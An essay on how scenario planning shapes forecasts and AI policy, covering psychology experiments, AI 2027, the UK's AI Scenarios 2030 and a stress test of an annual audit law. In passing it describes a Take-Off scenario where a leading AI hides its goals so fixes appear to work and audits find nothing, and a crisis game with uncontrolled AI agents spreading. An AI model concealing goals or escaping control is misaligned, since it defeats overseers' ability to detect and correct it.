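Causes do matter in some of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, though. They told students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the mistake when the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, so that the two were no longer linked. A scenario usually includes both pictures and causes, and we can't tell from these experiments which would affect its readers more.

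In 1982 the psychologists Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine things happening to themselves, such as winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. The participants then thought these events were more likely to happen to them, and imagining also influenced how they later behaved. Other researchers have found that repetition can strengthen the effect on judged probability. An official may come across a widely shared scenario in a newspaper, a briefing and a podcast in the same week, and could come to think it more likely even though the repeated accounts add no new evidence.

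### When the possibilities add up to 158%

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, tested whether scenario exercises make experts more accurate. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open*. Tetlock asked experts to imagine different ways Canada might break apart and the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

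The experts found each future more believable after exploring it but didn't lower their estimates for the others, so their probabilities added up to 1.58 instead of 1. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would correct the total, lowering a 40% estimate to about 25%, but it wouldn't correct the relative odds. The experts had raised their estimates for events that then didn't happen, which made their forecasts less accurate.

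Tetlock calls thinkers who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who explain most things with one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast better, but here the foxes who specialised in the subject did worst. Hedgehogs dismissed the strange futures and kept their original views. An open-minded official who knows a lot about AI may therefore be more likely than a stubborn colleague to give too much weight to a set of scenarios.

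This result is limited evidence about scenarios because Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made people take its break-up more seriously would have reduced their accuracy. Shell's managers took the possibility of a sudden oil shortage more seriously in the early 1970s, and they were right to. A fair test would need many questions, including some where the dramatic outcome occurred. But the 158% total is an error whatever happened to Canada, and a reader of the OECD's four trajectories could easily make the same mistake.

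### Wider ranges

Scenario planners reply that people start out far too sure of themselves. A range that someone is 90% sure contains the true answer typically contains it only about half the time. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) compared information-technology professionals with university students on questions about the professionals' industry and the students' university, and found the two groups about equally overconfident.

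Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios could help judgement. He had business students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, and they gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker thought this was because detail makes an extreme future seem likelier than it should, which can offset people's opposite bias of giving extreme futures too little thought.

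A simple example shows how the same tool can do harm or good. Suppose an official thinks that AI has a 10% chance of progressing very fast by 2030, an 80% chance of progressing at a middling pace and a 10% chance of stalling. Suppose also that reading a detailed story about a future doubles the weight that she gives it, and that she then scales her figures back to 100% (rounded here):

| | Fast | Middling | Stalled |
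|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| After a fast story | 18% | 73% | 9% |
| After a fast story and a stall story | 17% | 67% | 17% |

A reader who sees one story about fast AI progress shifts her forecast towards fast progress, though she has learned nothing about how likely it is. If she reads two stories, her forecast spreads out evenly. If she then forgets to scale her probabilities back to 100%, they add up to 120%. Tetlock's experts made the same error, and their totals were even higher.

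The wider forecast is an improvement only if the first one was too narrow, as it probably was for AI. The 2016 panel expected self-driving cars much too soon, while the forecasters Steinhardt quoted expected a mathematical gold medal three years too late.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) explain in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that the evidence is mixed on whether scenarios widen ranges. Schoemaker had no control group, but Kuhn and Sniezek did in 1996. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast such things as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had used none.

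Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, noticed that confidence rose in earlier experiments where researchers gave people scenarios, and fell in those where people had to write their own. Perhaps people find their own alternatives more plausible and relevant. This is only a promising guess, because it comes from comparing a handful of quite different experiments. If it is right, an official would gain more from writing scenarios about AI than from reading someone else's.

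### Highways, ports and homework

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on people making real plans. American transport agencies invited executives, planners and other experts to workshops about which roads, railways and port facilities to build over the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of professions similar across groups. The experts read their scenario, discussed it and judged the investments, then heard how the other groups had judged them.

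Scenarios changed what experts at a state transport department and an ocean port recommended, but barely changed their overall confidence. At the transport department, experts made 343 judgements before the workshop and again after it, and changed 55% of them. At the port, experts changed 69% of 285 judgements, while their average confidence moved only from 0.811 to 0.814.

After working with a single scenario, experts judged investments that would be useful in it more favourably and other investments less favourably. After hearing about all of the scenarios, they more strongly preferred investments that an agency could adapt later. There was no control group, so some of the change may have come from a day of discussion with other experts. Still, a labour ministry that reads only a story about mass unemployment and a defence ministry that reads only one about a race with China may well end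 up with different priorities.

People may also ignore scenarios they don't like. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 78 students to describe how they would finish an assignment if everything went well, if everything went badly, or as they realistically expected. In the pessimistic scenarios, students finished most of a day late. But when asked when they would actually finish, the students who had described those scenarios predicted more than a day early, much like the other students. None of the students expected to miss the deadline, but a fifth of them did. In a later experiment, people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting how long somebody else would take.

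The difference between judging oneself and judging others is relevant to AI safety, even though homework is a very different task. An AI company's managers could write an honest account of how their controls might fail and then leave their schedule unchanged. An outside reviewer who read the same account might be more willing to act on it.

*When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* reports an experiment in which people forecast demand for a product and decided how much to make. Some received only past sales, while others also received scenarios. The scenarios could make both the forecasts and the decisions worse. When a good record of past data exists, a vivid story can distract people from it.

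One way to keep the benefits of scenarios is to separate imagining futures from estimating probabilities. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) described researchers combining scenario planning with explicit probability forecasts. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* summarises a version that RAND and Metaculus have since proposed, in which scenarios supply the possible futures and a crowd of forecasters then estimates the probability of narrow, checkable events. Forecasters who have read the scenarios can still find them too convincing, but specific questions and a public score give them a reason to be careful.

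### Stories about AI

Fiction can change beliefs even when readers know that it is fiction. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found that the more absorbed readers were in a story, the closer their beliefs were to those it implied and the fewer false notes they noticed in it. Labelling the story as fact or as fiction generally made no difference. This casts doubt on a common defence of AI scenarios, that they are clearly labelled as something other than predictions. Readers may accept that label and still come away thinking the events are more likely.

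Some people also worry that stories of AI killing everyone distract the public from harms that are already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, such as bias. Throughout, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

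That is strong evidence that headlines about rogue AI don't distract ordinary readers from present harms such as biased hiring software. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a person can worry about both problems at once, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

The date in a scenario may affect readers less than its author hopes. Anil Menon, a political scientist at the University of California, Merced, and his colleague Zhang randomly gave Americans short texts with different dates for the arrival of AI that could threaten their jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told it was distant, and did not demand new policies. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, and more people may have seen AI do part of their job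 since then. Their texts were also much shorter than AI 2027. In other experiments, mock news articles about AI's risks or benefits did change people's attitudes.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern than warnings about extinction. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's findings on what people already worried about. Trippenbach and his coauthors work in campaigning, communications and policy, and aim to mobilise the public. A message can mobilise people and still leave them with a worse estimate of the risk.

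Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of AI 2027 on readers or officials. The nearest experiment, reported in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, had 42 participants from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a popular topic. They estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between America and China. About half of them first imagined being the American president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. Imagining this crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely, but with about 21 people in each group, all from one online community, the result is only a reason to run a larger experiment.

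Researchers could run a better test at little cost by randomly assigning several hundred officials to read AI 2027, a slower scenario, both, or a set of charts with no story. They could then ask the officials when they expect an automated coder, as a range of dates, and ask for probabilities that have to add up to 100%, repeating the questions after three months. They could also ask each official to divide a fixed budget, since a scenario might change priorities without changing forecasts, as happened at the transport agencies.

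### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the small investment research firm Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic disaster. In the memo, AI has worked as well as its supporters hoped, and AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. According to Baseline Crypto's *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a Crypto Opportunity*, unemployment in the scenario reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 38% from its 2026 peak of around 8,000.

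The preface calls the text "a scenario, not a prediction". According to the excerpt in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the purpose was to model a possibility few people had explored and to leave readers better prepared for unlikely but severe losses. That is a legitimate use of an exploratory scenario, but an investment memo with a date, an unemployment rate and a share index looks very much like a forecast.

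The essay drew more than 20 million views on the social network X, and share prices fell that week. Bloomberg wrote in *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) that the dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, described the essay as highly speculative financial fiction that had gripped Wall Street. He reported that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had rebutted it on economic grounds, arguing that the real crisis was ignorance of basic macroeconomics.

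Bloomberg's "partly" and "might" are justified, because several things could explain the fall. Fears about AI had already set off waves of selling over the previous year, so many investors were nervous before they read the essay. Citrini published it on a Sunday, when the stock market was closed, so Monday's prices also reflected everything else investors had learned over the weekend. The falling prices may also have led people to the essay, in which case some of its millions of views came from the fall and didn't help cause it.

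An economist could compare the companies named in the essay with similar unnamed companies over the first minutes of trading. Even that comparison would not be conclusive, because the named companies presumably already looked vulnerable to AI. Some traders may also have sold without believing the essay, because they expected others to sell.

Even if the essay did move prices, investors need not have found its story likely. Suppose that it caused the whole index to fall by 1%, and that the scenario would mean a fall of 38%. Leaving aside timing and investors' dislike of risk, the probability that they gave the scenario would have to rise by only

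1% / 38% ≈ 2.6 percentage points.

A story that nearly every investor still expects not to come true can therefore cause a visible fall in the market.

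## Using scenarios to test policy

An official can use a scenario to improve a policy even if she doubts it will come true. She asks what the policy would do in that future and where it would fail, then changes it or decides what to watch for. A policy that fails in several plausible futures probably needs work, whichever is most likely.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the fullest official guide to testing AI policy with scenarios. It starts from six critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly but whose course nobody knows, such as how fast AI improves, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. It combines these into five scenarios. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but far more people lose their jobs in Transformation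 Economy. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly every mental task and conceals goals of its own.

The Government Office for Science left new British policies out of all five scenarios. It had done the same in its first set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, so that officials could add a policy to each scenario and see what changed.

### Three exercises

In backcasting, officials work back from the future they want in 2030 and separate the steps Britain controls from those it can only influence. Kokotajlo and colleagues did something similar when writing *AI 2040*. In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the team recalls wanting America and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They then noticed that neither country could reliably check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology needed to do so didn't exist. They went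 back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it, and they also moved such a programme up their list of real priorities.

In a stress test, officials test one policy against all five scenarios. They ask what would help or hinder it in each, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or adapt today. The Office suggests giving priority to actions that are useful in more than one scenario.

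The last exercise adds a shock, which can be a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an event nobody expected. The Office's example of a failed policy is an agreement that AI systems must pass safety checks, which fails because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system across all its uses. Its example of a trend that stops is the big technology companies falling behind the frontier and failing to catch up. Its unexpected event is every country supporting the same safety standards. A government with no draft standards to offer could easily be unprepared even for this welcome event.

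### What the health department left out

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, and the Office presents this adaptation as an example to other departments. The department kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which all assume highly capable AI. It reasoned that the strategic question was now how the British system would deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI, rather than whether such AI would exist.

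Staff rewrote the other uncertainties in the department's terms. "Global cooperation" came to include whether Britain builds its AI or buys it, and "adoption" whether the health system gets locked in to one supplier's platform. They extended each scenario further into the future and compared the effects on patients, the workforce, social care and inequality.

They interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, officials and people from the AI industry about whether the scenarios were credible and complete. They then sorted the answers by theme and revised the scenarios.

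The choice of scenarios is defensible, since even Slow Burn assumes AI substantially more capable than today's. But by dropping Slow Burn, the department stopped testing policy against public opposition that discourages the use of AI in healthcare, and against a market crash in 2028 in which many start-ups collapse. A plan to train fewer radiologists because software will read the scans could look sound in all three scenarios the department kept but leave hospitals short of doctors in Slow Burn.

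Open Frontier is the only one of the five scenarios in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Without it, the department considers dependence on suppliers only in futures with fairly few suppliers. The department also misses the future in which criminals use freely available models to attack faster than defenders can respond, and hospitals are an obvious target. The people it interviewed could have pointed this out, but they were responding to only three of the scenarios. The department could cover most of the gap by taking a day to test its finished plan against the slow futures.

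### An illustration: annual audits in three futures

Suppose that a law requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year, as in Illinois's SB 315, and that the auditor checks whether the company follows its own published safety rules. Suppose also that "large" is defined as in California's SB 53 of 2025, which covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and take in more than $500 million a year. The scenarios below are the Office's, but the test is only an illustration.

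The law works best in Slow Burn. Models change slowly enough that a report is still roughly accurate when the next one is due. Companies cut spending on safety research after the crash, and an auditor would notice if they also stopped doing the tests they had promised. Audits might also help companies sell AI, because customers hold back partly over worries about reliability and legal liability. The law would do little about two of the main harms in this future, fake media and young people's dependence on AI companions, unless companies' safety rules happened to cover them.

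In Open Frontier, the audits are mostly ineffective. Open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones, and anyone can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. The auditor examines the company that made the model, but the harm comes from a criminal group running an altered copy. Many capable developers may also earn too little to count as large, and Western rules have little influence on the Chinese companies that supply much of the world.

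In Take-Off, the law covers the right companies, but its annual audits come too late. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold between audits. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold, and if it doubles every two months, 64-fold. The audit report would describe a model very different from the company's current one. The leading system in this scenario also hides its goals well enough that fixes appear to work, so a review of the company's paperwork would probably find nothing wrong. The leading American companies have also merged into a partnership with the government, which might exempt itself from the law.

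| Future | Early signs | Change to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Audit reports barely differ from one year to the next | Make routine audits lighter |
| Open Frontier | The best open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones; more attacks use models from unaudited developers | Audit a model before its developer publishes it; spend more on cyber defence |
| Take-Off | Companies' internal models are far ahead of public ones and do much of the research | Give auditors continuous access to internal models |

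Parliament could improve the law in all three scenarios by keeping the annual audit as a minimum and requiring another whenever a company starts using a much more capable model internally or is about to publish one. Extra audits would be rare in Slow Burn, so the change would cost little. In Open Frontier the auditor would at least see the model before anyone could copy it, and in Take-Off the auditor would not have to wait for the next annual audit. Companies could try to avoid the extra audits by improving a model in many small steps, so the law would have to count the total change since the last audit.

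### Making a policy survive a detailed story

The AI Futures Project thinks that anyone with a plan for advanced AI should write a plausible, detailed scenario in which the plan makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and some proposals fail when examined this way. For instance, someone who wants America to "beat China" to AGI has to decide what America would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, license the technology to China or simply enjoy the economic growth, and these lead to very different worlds. Someone who wants to retrain office workers has to say which jobs they would move to and how long it would be before AI could do those too.

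The AI Futures Project also asks whether each country and company in the story is acting in its own best interest. A scenario in which a treaty works only because nobody tries to cheat needs revision. A reader objected that leaders often act out of pride or impulse, citing President Trump's tariffs. The objection is fair, but the test is still useful if the writer treats self-interest as the default and explains any exceptions.

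The project uses legal liability for AI companies as its example of a policy that misses the main problem. It adds a strict liability law to the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 with a rival two months behind. The law may have prevented some risky product launches, but OpenBrain would hardly shut down its best model for fear of being sued later. This result depends largely on the scenario chosen, though. Liability would look better in a future where a company sells a faulty medical system and the courts still work. The project accepts this, and advises supporters of a modest policy to write a scenario in which the policy matters, then ask how far that scenario departs from the future they expect.

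Writing such a story is a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder has to submit when bidding for a contract. The project warns that describing a future in detail can make writers too confident in it, and recommends testing a policy in many different futures.

### Rating futures with and without a rule

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, tried to make this kind of test quantitative. They had GPT-4 write three short stories, set in America in 2029, about each of 50 harms that generative AI might do through the news media. Then they gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to be open about certain uses of AI, and told it to rewrite each story as if that law were in force. After discarding harms that GPT-4 had not depicted properly, they had 117 pairs of stories about 39 harms.

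The researchers recruited 234 people in the United States to rate the stories from 1 to 5. Six people read each pair, three of them starting with the original and three with the rewrite. Average severity was 3.66 for the originals and fell by 0.38 with the law. Raters also thought the harm would affect somewhat fewer people (a fall of 0.23), and found the two versions about equally plausible. The effect on severity varied by type of harm:

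| Harm | Change in severity with the law |
|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.89 |
| Personal autonomy | −0.72 |
| Jobs | −0.63 |
| Politics | −0.56 |
| Media quality | −0.34 |
| Education, security, social cohesion | not statistically significant |

These ratings measure how people react to stories about the law. They don't show what it would do, because GPT-4 wrote the law's effects into the endings. In one pair, an AI system invents a scandal that drives a politician out of a race. In the rewrite, the article is labeled as AI-written, and readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. Real readers often ignore labels. It is also hard to see why a label would save so many journalists' jobs. A good check would be having GPT-4 rewrite the stories under a law unrelated to the harm. If severity fell by nearly as much, the original result would mostly reflect GPT-4's tendency to write stories in which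 laws succeed.

The method may still help officials notice where it is not obvious how a law would work. Even though GPT-4 could invent a happy ending, raters saw no significant improvement in the stories about hacking.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, extended the method to combinations of policies. Members of the public had proposed 31 actions against political manipulation, and any subset of them could become a policy, which gives 2^31, or more than two billion, possibilities. The team had a computer search for subsets with a high value of

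α × (fall in perceived harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support).

The researchers used a language model matched to earlier human ratings to score the harm, and they estimated the costs themselves. With equal weights, the search picked a few cheap and popular actions. When the researchers gave most weight to reducing harm, it picked many more actions. A minister could use this to see how far a recommendation depends on the weight she gives to cost. However, the formula has no term for how likely each future is. The researchers dropped a set of policies if a story scored below 3 out of 5 for plausibility, which rarely happened. Above that threshold, a harm that seems moderately plausible can count as much as one that seems almost certain.

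### Twenty policies for five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the Brussels think tank that built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no factors, has tested policies without using probabilities. It presents its scenarios along two axes, one for whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or progress levels off, and the other for whether a single developer dominates or several compete. Each of the five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Arms Race, Diplomacy and Takeoff, has two endings.

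The endings are often more useful for testing policy than the axes. In Plateau, a leading company makes a last attempt at a breakthrough in 2027 with a training run five times larger than that of any public model. If it fails, AI shares crash, but people have time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is a cheap everyday tool. If it succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model, hackers remove the safeguards within weeks, and attacks overwhelm shops and local governments. An official who looked only at the axes would probably expect slow progress to be safe and miss the second ending.

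Evaluators for CFG's *AI Preparedness* rated more than forty policies for Europe on urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance across the five futures, and each evaluator chose a personal top ten. CFG kept twenty policies, including creating a single European capital market, hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, and using AI to defend critical infrastructure. CFG judged the single capital market critical in Big AI and Arms Race, where companies need enormous investment, and useful but less urgent in Plateau.

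This is a sensible way to find policies that a government is unlikely to regret. It also favours policies that are worthwhile for almost any reason, and half of the twenty are not specific to AI. European politicians, for example, were already debating a single capital market before it was tested against the Takeoff scenario. CFG says it gave less priority to measures suited to only one scenario, but some of the most valuable preparations may be of that kind. One example is a plan to keep hospitals working after the government shuts down an AI system they depend on. Such a plan could save many lives in one scenario but would be nearly worthless in the other four, so deciding whether to fund it requires some idea of how likely that one scenario is.

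### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its report. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the range of possible outcomes, and argues that more data or probability calculations can't remove deep uncertainty. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and study the decisions that lead to it.

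The Office doesn't entirely keep to its position. It tells officials to work out what to measure to learn which future is approaching, which only makes sense if evidence can make one future more likely than another. It also gives likelihoods in words, saying that it expects a few companies to go on dominating frontier AI, which would make Open Frontier less likely, and that its shocks are low-probability events.

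Critics argue that if a scenario comes without probabilities, readers will supply their own, and that planners can't avoid them anyway. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out that most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone has to judge which group is more likely.

That judgement often doesn't have to be precise. If a measure costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* in only one scenario, it is worth buying (leaving aside attitudes to risk) when the probability *p* of that scenario satisfies

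*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose the hospital plan costs £20 million and would prevent £2 billion of harm in Take-Off. It is worth funding if the chance of Take-Off is above 1%. An official who thinks the chance is 3% and a colleague who thinks it is 40% should both fund it, without needing to settle their disagreement. If the plan cost £200 million, the threshold would be 10% and the disagreement would matter. Departments could therefore calculate the threshold for each expensive measure first, then concentrate on cases where informed people's estimates fall on both sides of it.

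### The climate precedent

Climate scientists have argued for a quarter of a century about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published forty scenarios of future emissions and gave none of them a probability. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* the next year that policymakers would have to guess the odds themselves and would guess worse than the experts. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on what people choose to do, so scientists can't estimate their probability as they would for a physical quantity.

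A later case supports Schneider's side. In 2011 researchers published a pathway called RCP8.5, in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. It was the highest of four pathways and near the top of the range that modellers had projected for a world without climate policy. Many scientists and journalists nevertheless called it "business as usual", as if it showed where the world was heading.

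Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, argued that the emissions pathway RCP8.5 needed a fivefold increase in coal use this century. The pathway led to nearly 5°C of warming, whereas they thought existing policies pointed to around 3°C. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) answered in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* that the pathway had matched total emissions since 2005 to within 1% and was still the best guide to risks up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on uncertain land-use figures and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the pathway.

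Others defended RCP8.5 as a stress test. The climate might respond more strongly than expected to a given amount of carbon, and an engineer designing a sea wall to last a century needs to know about bad outcomes. That justifies keeping an extreme scenario, but not calling it the default. A reader of the UK report could likewise mistake Take-Off for the default, especially because the Office left out any British government response. A scenario without new policy is useful for testing policies, but it isn't a forecast, because a government that reads the report may act on it.

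### Tying futures to questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) proposed combining scenarios with forecasts. Planners first imagine several futures without considering how likely each one is. They then write questions that will have clear answers in the near term, and whose answers would differ depending on which future is approaching, and give them to skilled forecasters. As the forecasts change and the answers arrive, the planners learn which scenario deserves more attention.

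For the audit law, an official might ask whether an open-weight model will trail the best closed model by three months or less by the end of 2027, and whether any company will admit to using a model internally for six months before releasing it. A yes to the first question would be evidence for the Open Frontier scenario, and a yes to the second would be evidence for Take-Off. Each question needs an agreed test and a judge, since companies have reasons to dispute the result. Several questions per scenario are better than one, because a single answer can have a cause unrelated to the scenario.

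CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* also calls on governments to pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. CFG has begun doing this with its own scenarios. For each one, it projects the size of the largest training run. Growth starts at 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Takeoff, then slows. It also projects scores on RE-Bench, the test of AI research skills, starting from 0.75 in 2024, where 1 equals a strong human solution. CFG calls these figures illustrations and trusts the differences between scenarios more than any single number.

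The projections would help an official tell fast progress from slow, but would be less useful for anticipating political developments. The Arms Race and Diplomacy scenarios have the same RE-Bench scores until 2027. They diverge only when a serious AI accident pushes governments to cooperate in Diplomacy and a state-backed training run goes ahead in Arms Race. An official who wanted early warning of either scenario would have to watch defence budgets and negotiations as well as test scores.

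### Evidence that it helps

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its first scenarios and regularly ask for them. The health department's published case study describes how it adapted the scenarios, but does not mention any strategy the department changed as a result.

The transport workshops that Phadnis and colleagues studied come closer, because experts there changed more than half of their judgements about real investments. Nobody can yet say whether the new judgements were better, since the plans covered thirty years. In a 2013 experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made the students less sensitive to how a problem was worded and improved the quality of their decisions. This result is encouraging but only weakly relevant, because a business exercise has a far clearer right answer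 than a law on AI.

Crisis games offer another kind of evidence. RAND ran the same AI scenario four times with different participants, who had to advise the American president. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, and about a week later in the game they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were still spreading. Repeating a scenario shows which advice comes up in every group and which depends on one persuasive person. But four groups can agree on a bad idea, particularly if their members had the same training.

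A government could collect better evidence while running the workshops. Before each workshop, a department would write down its plan and budget, and afterwards record every change and the scenario that prompted it. The Office could also randomly choose some departments to hold their workshops a year before others. By 2030 it would know whether the early group had spotted failing policies sooner and spent less on repairing them.
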